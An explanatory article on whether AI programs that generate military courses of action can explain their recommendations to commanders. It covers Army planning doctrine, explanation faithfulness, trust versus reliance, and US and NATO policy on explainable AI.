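# Explainability and commander trust in machine-generated courses of action

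## What does it mean for a machine to recommend and explain a course of action?

A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for a military mission, specifying which forces do what, where, when and for what purpose. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), by Army Research Laboratory researchers and their partners, defines it more loosely as a potential solution to an identified problem, and requires that it accomplish the mission within the time, space and resources available. Officers have traditionally taken hours, days or weeks to work out such plans. Computer programs can now write and rank them in seconds, but some of the most capable give no reasons that a person could follow.

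Suppose a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, must seize a river crossing by dawn so that a larger force can cross. The northern route is a short paved road under a ridge that the enemy probably holds. The southern route winds through forest, takes four hours longer and has few defenders. "Go north, with artillery firing on the ridge from 0400" is one COA, and "go south, leaving at dusk" is another. A program might estimate a 70 percent chance of success with 12 percent casualties for the northern plan, and a 60 percent chance with 5 percent casualties for the southern plan, and recommend going north.

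The commander is the officer who chooses between courses of action (COAs) and is responsible for the result. The staff are the officers who gather information on matters such as the enemy, terrain and supplies, and turn it into options. Richards and Arrington (2026) write in *The Machine Staff* that staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the data that bears on what is possible. Under the military decision-making process (MDMP), the US Army's seven-step planning procedure, the staff develops and compares COAs and the commander approves one. In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division write that the commander frames the problem, picks the decisive operation and accepts the risk, while the staff compares options and writes the orders. A program that recommends a COA does a staff officer's job. It is a decision-support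 system, which is software that recommends or ranks options while a person makes the decision.

### The programs that write plans

The simplest planning programs are rule-based. Experts write doctrine as explicit rules. For example, a rule might forbid a road march below high ground until artillery has hit the high ground. If the program rejects the northern route, the rule that excluded it is the reason. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a 2026 paper by the South Korean defense researchers Park, Shim and Kim, credits such systems with high interpretability and reliability but says simple rule-based simulations struggle with the number of variables on a modern battlefield.

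A search planner starts with a situation, a goal and a model of the available actions, which specifies what each action requires and changes. It looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) notes that planners typically do this by heuristic search, which is guided by a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) argue in *Explainable Planning* that this design makes explanation easier. The model describes only which actions are possible, and a separate search procedure chooses among them, so a staff officer can read the model and dispute it ("that road will not carry tanks") without knowing how the search runs.

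Deep reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rules for choosing actions with a policy, a learned rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. A neural network plays through simulated missions repeatedly, and training adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. The resulting policy is spread across the network's weights. People call such a system a black box because an officer can see the map that goes in and the move that comes out but cannot follow the computation between them.

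Large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, can write a plan from a description of the mission. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes one such system, COA-GPT, which takes mission information as text or images, uses military doctrine supplied with the request, and returns courses of action within seconds. A language model will also give reasons if a user asks for them. The same network generates both the plan and the reasons, so a sensible explanation that cites a ridge does not prove that the ridge affected the choice.

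Tools that produce options for commanders are already entering headquarters. The Pentagon launched one called Agent Network in June 2026. According to Richards and Arrington, it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and uses what it finds to produce options within seconds, while people still choose the targets.

### Where the recommendation arrives

Park and colleagues are unusually explicit about how such a program would fit into planning, which they divide into four steps. In mission analysis, a language model extracts the tasks and the purpose from the higher headquarters' order. In COA development, software combines terrain, estimated enemy positions and friendly forces to generate candidates. In COA analysis, a simulated wargame plays each candidate against the enemy's most likely plan. In COA selection, the system compares the results on probability of success, expected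 damage and reliability, and recommends the best. Their worked example also uses a battalion, which must secure Hill 500 and Route 1 against two companies and a platoon in front and a reduced company behind. The ridges run across the battlefield and favor the defender, while the road runs lengthwise and helps the attacker move.

The recommendation reaches the commander at the fourth step. Park and colleagues say the interface should then show how the system derived each predicted outcome, in which phase of the operation an advantage or disadvantage appears, and what may need adjusting. They also want explanations at every earlier step, and they leave final authority with the human commander.

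The paper proposes a design without testing it on real commanders, and it does not specify a method for producing these justifications. Its main device is the division into steps, which lets a staff trace a recommendation back from the ranking to the wargame, and from the wargame to the map of the enemy. This is useful because an officer who finds a misplaced enemy company on the map has reason to doubt the ranking. But Park and colleagues also want to replace today's rule-based wargames with learned ones. If a learned model produced the 70 percent figure for the northern route, the staff could not trace how it arrived at that figure, which is the one the commander wants to ask about.

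The captains of the 101st Airborne drew the boundary much earlier. In their exercise, AI tools extracted tasks from the division's order and turned a spoken plan into a correctly formatted one, but the plans officer built the COAs at the map with the commander and the operations officer. Nobody needs the machine to justify a plan made this way, because the people who made it are there to explain it. Machine explanation becomes necessary when the software is used in the steps where a plan is chosen.

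### Four requests that share one word

A commander who asks for an explanation could want to know any of four things: why the system chose this option, why it did not choose another, when it fails, or how it computes its answers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built its Explainable AI program around questions like these. The program's industry-day slides list "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When do you fail?" among the questions a user is left with (DARPA, 2025).

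When a commander asks why the program chose an option, the answer is sometimes only that an early action makes a later one possible. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer in the afternoon, for no visible reason. It did so because the network would have had no slack left to make the change by the evening peak. At the crossing, engineers might similarly move at midnight because their bridge has to be in place at dawn. A weaker answer lists the evidence. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, requires a justification traceable to the data sources that the software consulted. This would tell the commander which map and weather forecast the program used, but not how much weight it gave to either.

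*Why not another?* Fox and colleagues suspect that many people who ask "why did you do A?" really mean "I would have done B". Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) found some evidence for this in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. They showed 15 people plans for three different problems and collected 168 questions, 157 of which were "why" questions. They classed about nine in ten of the 168 as contrastive, meaning of the form "why A rather than B?". That figure overstates the support a little, because the largest group, 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan rather than absent from it, which is hard to tell apart from a plain "why this?". Another 35 asked why the plan used one action and not a specific other one at the same point.

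For a search planner, Krarup and colleagues turn the commander's question into a constraint, add it to the planning problem and run the same planner again. "Why not south?" becomes "no unit may use the northern road", and the commander gets the best southern plan to compare with the original. Because the method treats the planner as a black box, the comparison doesn't show how the planner works. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses language models as an interface to such a system, so that users can ask questions like "why not" and "what if". The answers name the goals that the user would have to give up to get the alternative.

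Comparing plans also requires a criterion. Fox and colleagues point out that one plan can take longer but be cheaper than another, so the better choice depends on the relative value of time and money. In the invented case, north is more likely to succeed, but south would have fewer casualties. A commander who is told that north is more likely to succeed may have found a difference between the program's priorities and their own rather than an error.

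A commander cannot learn when a system fails from an explanation of one decision, however good, because that requires knowing how the system behaves across a range of cases, such as fog, a deceptive enemy or a river in flood. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, distinguishes local explanations, which justify one decision, from global explanations, which describe how the system works in general. It treats a good mental model, the user's working picture of how a system behaves and when it fails, as an important goal of explanation.

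Engineers need an answer to *How does it compute?* to find faults, but even a complete answer may be useless to a commander. Fox and colleagues warn against restating the algorithm in ordinary language, since "because it got me closer to the goal" is true of almost every step in almost every plan. Users probably want such answers more when a system is new. The participants in Krarup and colleagues' study already knew the planning model well. The same paper reports that when engineers introduced automated planning to control drilling, users first asked global questions to check the model, then asked about particular decisions once they trusted it. A headquarters in its first week with a COA generator may well ask more "how" and "when" questions than the study's 168 questions suggest.

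### Readable, convincing and faithful

There are two ways to explain a machine's choice. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own computation can serve as the explanation. The standard example is a decision tree, a branching series of questions. The other is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the choice after training. The case for post-hoc explanation rests on a trade-off between transparency and accuracy. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) reported that DARPA, at the start of its explainable AI program, held that deep learning was the least transparent kind of system and that the easiest kinds to understand were less accurate.

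LIME and SHAP are two widely used post-hoc tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a single output. For example, they might indicate that the ridge counted heavily against the northern route and the road surface counted in its favor. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) notes that such local explanations can differ between nearly identical inputs. If shifting one enemy platoon by a hundred meters reverses the stated reasons but not the recommendation, a staff officer could reasonably question whether those reasons describe how the system reached it.

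That worry is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the model's choice. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from how meaningful an explanation is to its readers. Suppose the program favors north only because it learned in a simulator where the enemy always held the north lightly. If a post-hoc explanation attributes the choice to the fast road, the commander can confirm on the map that the road is fast and find the explanation convincing. But the road's speed played no part in the program's choice, and the explanation gives no warning that the recommendation will be bad if the enemy holds the north in strength.

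Plain factual errors are easier to catch than unfaithful explanations. The officers writing for the Modern War Institute found invented names for control measures in their tools' polished output, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Their section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as validated. Checking an explanation against the map and the order does not show whether it is unfaithful, because every statement in it about the terrain may be correct.

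### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system will perform as expected, and reliance is acting on its output. Researchers define trust in more than one way. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, defines it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. But researchers broadly agree that trust is an attitude and reliance is behavior. A questionnaire can measure trust, while measuring reliance requires observing what people do. Even then, reliance can be hard to identify. A commander who has already decided to go north and then receives a recommendation to go north has agreed with the program without necessarily relying on it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this problem by looking at cases where a person's first decision differs from the AI's and counting how often the person switches.

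Neither measure shows whether the person was right to follow the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes this point and calls for a separate measure of correct reliance. High trust is not good in itself. In *Adjust for Trust*, it is associated with accepting wrong recommendations, and low trust with rejecting correct ones. A headquarters should want calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand.

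Suppose the program recommends that the battalion at the crossing go north but gives no reasons anyone can follow. Suppose also that its plans have done better than the staff's by some test that does not depend on its explanations. Whether the commander would act on the recommendation is a question about reliance, which experiments and the experience of other professions can help to answer. Evidence about behavior alone cannot settle whether the commander should act on it, because that also depends on how far the program's record applies to this river and this enemy, and on what the reasons were supposed to do for the commander.

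## Why do military planners have to give reasons for a course of action?

Officers write down the reasons for a plan because different people make it, approve it and carry it out. The company leaders who will do the fighting were often absent when the others decided on it. The military decision-making process (MDMP) produces documents and briefings that pass the reasoning on.

The U.S. Army's field manual *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022) took over the chapter on the process from an older manual, FM 6-0. A newer edition of FM 5-0 followed in November 2024. The method appears to have changed little. *Planning* (Pitts, 2025), a guide by a retired colonel who teaches tactics at the Command and General Staff College, uses the same five tests for a plan as the 2016 edition of FM 6-0. That edition also specifies what a staff must record and for whom.

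### From the mission to a set of plans

In the first step, receipt of mission, the headquarters alerts the staff, works out how much time it has and collects the maps and orders it needs. In the second, mission analysis, the staff separates what it knows from what it has to assume, and drafts a mission statement covering who will do what, when, where and why. For the battalion at the river, the statement might read "By 0500 the battalion seizes the crossing so that the brigade can cross," with the last clause giving the purpose.

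During mission analysis the staff also decides how it will judge the plans later. The executive officer, who coordinates the staff, proposes criteria such as speed or protection and gives each one a weight. The commander adjusts and approves them. The Army sets the criteria before analyzing any plan to remove a source of bias, since officers who already had a favorite could choose criteria that suited it. The Marines work in the same order. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a training page, a commander uses experience and judgment to pick the criteria before the wargame, and mentions tempo, risk, supply, politics and friendly casualties.

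COA development is the third step. The staff compares the two sides' strength, often starting from historical ratios, such as three attackers for every defender in a prepared position. The Army forbids planners from recommending a plan based on these ratios alone, because morale, training and leadership also matter and are hard to measure. The staff then outlines several COAs and screens each against five criteria.

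A COA is feasible if the unit can accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources it has. The southern route is not feasible if a column leaving at dusk cannot reach the river by dawn. A COA is acceptable if the advantage justifies the likely losses and risk, and suitable if it accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent and guidance. A plan that took the riverbank but left enemy guns covering the water would be unsuitable, because the brigade could not cross. COAs are distinguishable if they differ significantly, so going north at 0400 and going north at 0430 count as one plan. A complete COA shows how the main attack accomplishes the mission, how other actions prepare the way for it, and how both will be supplied.

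Software can use distances, speeds and fuel to check whether a course of action is feasible. Acceptability is harder to delegate to software, because someone has to decide whether the crossing is worth losing 12 percent of the battalion.

The staff briefs the commander on the surviving COAs, using a written statement and a sketch for each. The Army also requires a rationale for every COA. The rationale includes the critical events, the staff's deductions from comparing strengths, the reason for each unit's position on the sketch, and the effect on civilians. The commander may accept a COA, change it, combine it with another or reject them all. If a program supplies only a sketch and a score, the staff has nothing to put in the rationale.

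### The wargame

In the fourth step, COA analysis, the staff plays each plan against the enemy in a fixed cycle in which the side with the initiative acts, the other side reacts, and the first side counteracts. In the Army's sample, a task force attacks an enemy company, a second enemy company counterattacks, and another friendly task force suppresses the second company. The staff records which units the exchange requires, how long it lasts, and what the commander would need to know at that moment, in this case the location of the enemy's armored reserve. The cycle repeats until the event is over or the commander turns to a different COA.

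At the crossing, the battalion might start up the paved road, the enemy on the ridge might open fire, and the battalion's artillery might shell the ridge while one company climbs it. By working out the timing, the staff could discover that the guns would run out of shells before the company reached the top. That would be a reason to choose the southern route or bring more shells.

This exercise produces many of the staff's arguments for and against a plan, and the record lets others check them. A simulation that plays the northern plan ten thousand times and reports a 70 percent success rate examines far more cases, but an officer could not find the problem with the shells from the percentage alone. The software would have to keep a log of individual games, and someone would have to read it.

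The Army also tells officers in the wargame not to defend a COA because they wrote it or be influenced by what they think the commander wants. They must wait until the wargame is over before comparing COAs.

The staff compares courses of action in the fifth step, and the commander approves one in the sixth. In the seventh, the staff writes the operations order, which tells subordinate and neighboring units what to do. The main products give different readers different parts of the reasoning.

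| Product | What it records | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Who does what, when, where and why | The commander, then subordinate units |
| Commander's intent | The purpose, key tasks and desired end state, in a few sentences | Leaders down to two levels below |
| Evaluation criteria | The standards for judging COAs, with their weights | The staff and commander, when comparing COAs |
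| COA statement and sketch | The task and purpose of each subordinate unit, and its place on the map | The commander, at the COA briefing |
| Synchronization matrix | What each unit, the enemy and civilians do in each phase of the wargame | The staff, when comparing COAs and writing orders |
| Decision support template | The choices likely to come up during the operation | The commander and staff, during the operation |
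| Operations order | The approved plan | Subordinate and neighboring units |

### A decision matrix

To compare COAs, a staff can score each one on the commander's criteria, multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add up the results. In the invented matrix below, plan A takes the northern route, plan B takes the southern route, and plan C splits the battalion between the two. The staff ranks the plans on each criterion, from 3 for the best to 1 for the worst, and counts speed double.

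| Criterion | Weight | A: north | B: south | C: both routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Protection | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Simplicity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **9** | **8** | **7** |
| Total with equal weights | | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Plan A scores 2 × 3 for speed, 1 for protection and 2 for simplicity, for a total of 9. This is one point more than Plan B, and the staff recommends going north. If all three criteria count equally, B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 5. With the other two weights left at 1, A beats B only if the weight on speed is above 1.5. The recommendation therefore depends on a judgment that speed matters more than one and a half times as much as either protection or simplicity.

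A commander can dispute the judgment that speed deserves double weight without redoing any of the staff's work. If the brigade has just reported that it will reach the river at noon instead of dawn, speed no longer deserves that weight, and the battalion should go south. The commander can also see that C isn't worth arguing about, because no choice of weights makes it the outright winner. The scores are open to challenge too, because they are only ranks. A gets 3 for speed and C gets 2 whether the gap between them is ten minutes or three hours.

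A program that prints only "go north" must have weighed speed against protection to rank the plans, but it does not show the commander how much weight it gave each or how close the southern plan came. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* calls for interfaces that show a short list of the best and nearly best options, with estimates of risk and reward. This would show that the southern plan was a close second. The commander would still need the weights that the program actually used to know what could reverse the order.

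The commander is responsible for weighting the evaluation criteria because the weights express what the commander is willing to give up. Marine Corps University's *5-13 Pos Eval Criteria* separates the five screening tests that every plan must pass from the criteria the commander sets, which may include speed, force protection or a limit on casualties.

A matrix can also make unreliable numbers look sound. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) gives the example of Vietnam, where the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and only 2 percent of American commanders considered the measure effective, according to a later study by General Douglas Kinnard. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, does not reject numbers in planning, and cites a study of 752 battles in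 support of force ratios and casualty estimates. But a commander needs to be able to ask where a score in the matrix came from, as well as how much weight it was given.

### What subordinates do with the purpose

The reasons for a plan remain useful after the commander has approved it. Western armies practice mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates an objective and trusts them to decide how to reach it without asking permission for each change. The Army wants the commander's intent to be three to five sentences long and easy to remember, so that leaders two levels down can act on it when the plan breaks down.

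Pitts compares two versions of one order. An inexperienced staff tells a platoon to establish a particular firing position in order to fix the enemy (hold them in place) north of an objective. An experienced staff tells it to fix the enemy there so that they cannot reinforce the objective. A platoon given the first order may think it has succeeded once it reaches the firing position, while one given the second can look for another place to shoot from if it cannot reach that position.

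Suppose a program places a company beside a river ford without explaining why, and the staff guess that it is there to block a retreat. If the plan depends on the company stopping reinforcements from crossing, a captain who acts on the guess could leave the ford and let them across. The guess is more dangerous here than having no stated purpose, because a captain without one would probably call headquarters before moving.

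Subordinates need more than a purpose. Pitts observed a British battle group whose commander issued an order containing only intent. Its two tank companies both attacked hard and within that intent, but on a wide front where neither could support the other, and the enemy defeated them one after the other. Opinions also differ on what an intent should contain. Vego (2018), in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, argues that it should describe only the military end state, because purposes, methods and lists of key tasks narrow a subordinate's freedom. Both sides want subordinates to know what result the commander wants, which they cannot learn from a list of movements.

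At a 2019 symposium, Ben Jensen, a professor of strategic studies at Marine Corps University, called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether it was fundamentally irreconcilable with algorithms that take choices away from individuals. C4ISRNET reported his remark and also quoted Robert Brown, director of a Pentagon task force, on units that lose their data during a mission they still have to finish. A unit that has lost contact with the software cannot get a new plan from it, but can carry on if someone told it the purpose beforehand. The answer to Jensen's question therefore probably depends on whether the algorithm's advice includes the purpose of the plan.

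### Assumptions and responsibility

A branch plan is a prepared change to the main plan, and planners can write one only if they know what the main plan assumes. Pitts writes branches in the form "if this and this, then that". For example, if scouts see an enemy company east of a certain line and few enemy forces in the north, then one friendly company moves to a blocking position in the south. The headquarters knows from the condition what to watch for. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, describes how the cell that plans a division's next fight takes over a plan and its assumptions, uses new reports to confirm or refute each assumption, and adjusts the plan.

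Assumptions do not help a staff that has not been told about them. In one exercise that Pitts describes, the enemy sat at an obstacle for 20 minutes without anyone seeing or shooting at them, then went around it and broke through the southern flank. The battalion commander said, "I knew they were going to do that!" but had told nobody. A program that recommends the northern road without showing that it assumes a weakly held ridge puts the headquarters in much the same position as that commander's staff, since nobody knows to watch the ridge.

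Stated assumptions also help officers find mistakes. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns in its 2015 handbook that errors made early in the MDMP cause more and more trouble as planning continues. Vego describes the traditional estimate, a commander's reasoning toward a decision, as a chain in which each step must be justified by the one before it, so an officer can trace a bad conclusion back to its source.

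Someone also has to answer for the decision. Vego holds that the commander, "and nobody else", should be responsible for it. Part of that responsibility is legal, and the Army has a military lawyer advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement for every COA in the wargame. A commander who sent the battalion north and lost a third of it would have to explain why the risk was reasonable at the time. "The program ranked it first" would be only a partial answer, because the commander would still have to explain why they trusted the ranking.

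Vego also sees the staff's many briefings as a sign of a problem. A commander who took a full part in the reasoning would not need the staff to explain it. Some of the demand for explanation therefore comes from delegation, and it grows as commanders hand over more of the thinking to officers or software.

### How commanders really decide

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that in practice they seldom compared options. The commanders recognized a fire as a familiar type, thought of an action that usually worked, and imagined carrying it out. They gave the order if they saw no problem, and otherwise modified the action or moved on to the next one. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making, and later studies found similar behavior among military officers.

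A commander who decides this way can often say what looked familiar and why the action should work, but may be unable to explain why the force shouldn't go south, having never considered it. Critics of the MDMP have used such findings against it. Hammel, in *The 7-Step Model*, a 2004 Army monograph, calls the process tried and proven but acknowledges that some critics think it is the wrong tool for future forces and that completing every step takes a great deal of time. Klein's interviews don't settle that dispute, because they relied on people's memories of their own thinking and concerned decisions made in seconds or minutes. A staff may have a day or more and has to coordinate hundreds of people.

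Staffs with more time also don't fully follow the manual. Harrell reports that in most of the large exercises Army trainers observe, divisions skip COA analysis, the step that would have tested the plan. According to Pitts, battalion wargames tend to happen late at night, and the participants soon answer "no change" to every question. Both accounts come from exercises, and many of the staffs Pitts watched had recently formed. A practiced wartime staff might do better, though it would also have less time.

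Some of the reasons that staffs write down are probably rationalizations, a human form of the unfaithful explanation. The Army tells planners not to develop one good COA among several "throwaway" ones, presumably because some do. A staff with a favorite can set two hopeless plans beside it, fill in a matrix and present a comparison it never made. The paperwork would look the same as that of a staff that had honestly compared three plans.

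It seems, then, that people ask machines to meet a standard that officers often miss. People usually defend a commander's unexplained judgment by pointing to experience. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist much more skeptical of intuition, agreed in a 2009 paper that expert intuition deserves trust where the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had good feedback. Fires meet those conditions better than wars do, since a fire officer attends hundreds of fires and soon learns what worked. Pitts warns that an officer who has trained six times in the desert will bring a desert plan to the hills and narrow tracks of Germany. A machine-learning program can fail in the same way outside the situations it trained on, so unfamiliar ground is a reason to question both the officer and the program.

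Officers still have some advantages over a machine. A superior can ask a commander what would change the plan and get an answer about a case nobody had considered. Officers also share training and doctrine, which makes their mistakes easier for colleagues to anticipate. Unlike a program, a commander can be punished and so has a reason to be careful. These differences are reasons to ask more of a machine, but they do not show that its plans are worse.

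Under the MDMP, an officer who has a hunch about the southern route does not have to say where the hunch came from. The staff identifies what the plan assumes, wargames it against the enemy and compares it with the alternatives. A battalion could treat a machine's plan the same way, as a suggestion that comes without an explanation. If the plan held up, the staff would have its own reasons for it and could use them to write orders and branches.

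The staff can check a machine-generated plan by wargaming it, but only if the wargame can detect what is good about the plan. If the program rates one plan far above the others and the staff finds it ordinary after a careful wargame, the program may have found an advantage that the officers missed, or it may be exploiting a flaw in its simulator that would give no advantage in a real operation. The synchronization matrix, which shows what each unit does and when, would look the same in both cases.

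## Which defence policies require AI recommendations to be explainable?

None of the main American and NATO policies on military AI clearly requires a program to show a commander why it recommended a particular course of action. Most call for developers to document how they built and tested a system, or for armed forces to train the people who use it. One American directive contains the word "explainable", but applies to weapons, so it doesn't cover software that only writes plans.

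### From "traceable" to "explainable"

In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. None of them uses the word "explainable", but the traceable principle comes closest to requiring explanations. It requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how people develop and operate it, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation".

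For the program at the river crossing, a developer could probably satisfy this principle with a file describing the network, the simulated battles it trained on and its test results. The file could be very useful if, for example, it showed that the simulated enemy always held the north lightly. But it would be the same for every recommendation, so the commander could not learn from it why the program made tonight's recommendation. The principles are also department policy rather than law, and they let the department decide who counts as relevant and how much understanding is appropriate.

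The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reprints the principles and also requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Paul Scharre, who annotated the directive for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), noted that this clause was new. He connected it with deep learning, which often has problems with transparency and took off in 2012, the year of the original directive.

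The clause requires less than it first appears to, because it covers technologies and data sources and does not mention individual decisions. It also requires that personnel be able to explain the technology, but does not require the technology to explain itself to them. An engineer who could describe how the network works and where its data came from would arguably satisfy it. How explainable a weapon's technology must be depends on how serious an unintended attack would be. A separate paragraph requires that operators get an interface they can readily understand and clear feedback on the system's status.

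The directive binds the whole department, including the military services and the combatant commands, but it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A program that only recommends the northern road therefore appears to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would bring targeting software under the directive. It is much less clear whether it would also cover a program that chooses between two roads, several steps before anyone selects a target.

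### NATO and other texts

NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. One of the six principles is "explainability and traceability". It asks that AI applications be appropriately understandable and transparent, and names review methods, sources and procedures as the means. This is closer to auditing the system than to explaining its recommendations to a commander. The principle on responsibility repeats the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

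The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding. Endorsing states agree to make methods, data and documentation transparent to their own defense personnel, and to train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of checking it. They do not commit to explaining individual outputs.

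*Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) is guidance that U.S. Air Force officers apply with judgment in their own work, so it cannot oblige a contractor to build explanations into a planning program.

| Text | Force | Must the system explain a single recommendation? | What the text relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ethical principles (2020) | Department policy | No | Documentation, and personnel who understand the system |
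| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding on the department, for weapons | Only on a generous reading | Explainable technology and data, testing, training |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Political commitment | No | Understandable applications and review procedures |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Not legally binding | No | Documentation and training |
| Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 (2025) | Guidance for airmen | Cannot require it | Officers' judgment |

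Other governments have built their policies around human control. The Cove reports that British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and that 42 states advocated "meaningful human control" in a September 2025 statement on autonomous weapons. Neither phrase specifies how much a commander must know. A commander who can reject the northern plan controls the decision in one sense, but has little basis for rejecting it if the program gives only a score.

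### What changed in 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a new AI strategy on January 9. The six-page memorandum does not require explainability. The closest it comes is a promise of "interpretable results" from an intelligence project on deterrence. It makes no such promise for Agent Network, the tool for generating options, which it created to support decisions from campaign planning to strikes.

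The strategy puts speed first. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and ordered the department to be able to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That schedule leaves little time to write and read the documentation that the traceable principle calls for. Staff may also have to switch models soon after learning how the current one fails.

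Hegseth left the 2020 principles in place but told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Neither the principles nor Directive 3000.09 is set by statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive either.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A system that cannot explain its recommendations could meet that definition if officers monitored its results and could switch it off. The memorandum also requires standard testing methods and a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations,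 but it does not require explanations.

The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which put the deadline in early September. In July, Just Security, a website on national security law, still described the update as pending. A new version may since have replaced the 2023 wording, including the clause on explainability.

### What Congress has required

A statutory rule would be harder to remove because the board cannot waive it. Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 orders a Pentagon team to write, by June 2027, a standard framework for assessing AI models (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation of development, and compliance with ethical principles. If the team uses the 2020 principles, traceability would gain some legal basis.

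However, Congress set no threshold for any of these, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users. A planning program that served the plans officers of a few divisions could easily be one of them.

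Section 1061 of the same act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and to explain why. The notice would reveal a decision to drop the directive's requirements for a weapon but would not prevent it.

The draft bills for fiscal year 2027 come closer to covering planning software. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would extend Pentagon policy to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" operational decisions about the use of force. That would seem to include a program that recommends attacking up the northern road. The House draft calls for rules on testing, human involvement and auditability. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's version would require systems to keep records of the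 data and logic behind target selection.

An audit record is useful mainly after the event. If the northern attack failed, investigators could learn from the log that the program had used a two-day-old report of the enemy's position. The commander would have needed to know this before the attack, but a duty to keep records does not ensure that anyone sees them in time. Both drafts had passed only their committees by mid-June, and Basumallik and colleagues caution that the final text on autonomous weapons may differ substantially.

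### Explanations before, during and after a decision

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a National Academies expert committee, divides transparency into two parts. Display transparency gives a user a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, while explainability provides a backward-looking account of the logic, process or factors behind an action or recommendation. At the crossing, a display might show that the program places one enemy company on the ridge and has had no new reports for three hours. An explanation would give the reasons it ranked north above south.

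The committee believes people under time pressure will rely mainly on the display. They cannot absorb a long explanation while the workload is high, so explanations help mostly by improving their mental model for next time. A commander whose lead company has just come under fire needs to know that the reports on the enemy are three hours old, and can study the ranking of courses of action later.

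This is an expert judgment, and researchers disagree about part of it. Some think real-time displays matter more for learning systems, because users' understanding of a system that keeps changing soon goes out of date. The committee reports that others think people in combat will be too busy even for the display, and should get the information they need from training and briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. A review of 15 studies found good support for the benefits of transparency, but the studies tested such different kinds of information that the committee could not say which kind a user most needs in the moment.

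The committee's view gives little support for leaving explanations out of planning software. The committee says both kinds of transparency can directly affect decisions when there is time to use them, and its example of a suitable moment for an explanation is after a system has recommended a course of action and before anyone has decided. A battalion staff with a day to plan has time to use an explanation at that point.

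### Who should define trust?

Some critics think explainability does not belong in policy. Plummer (2025), in the War on the Rocks website article *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, describes three groups who might define trustworthy AI for the Pentagon. Engineers would define it as technical assurance, such as resistance to tampering, and might produce secure systems that are brittle in use. Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers would define it around explainability and human oversight. Operators would judge a system by whether it works in the field and whether people use it.

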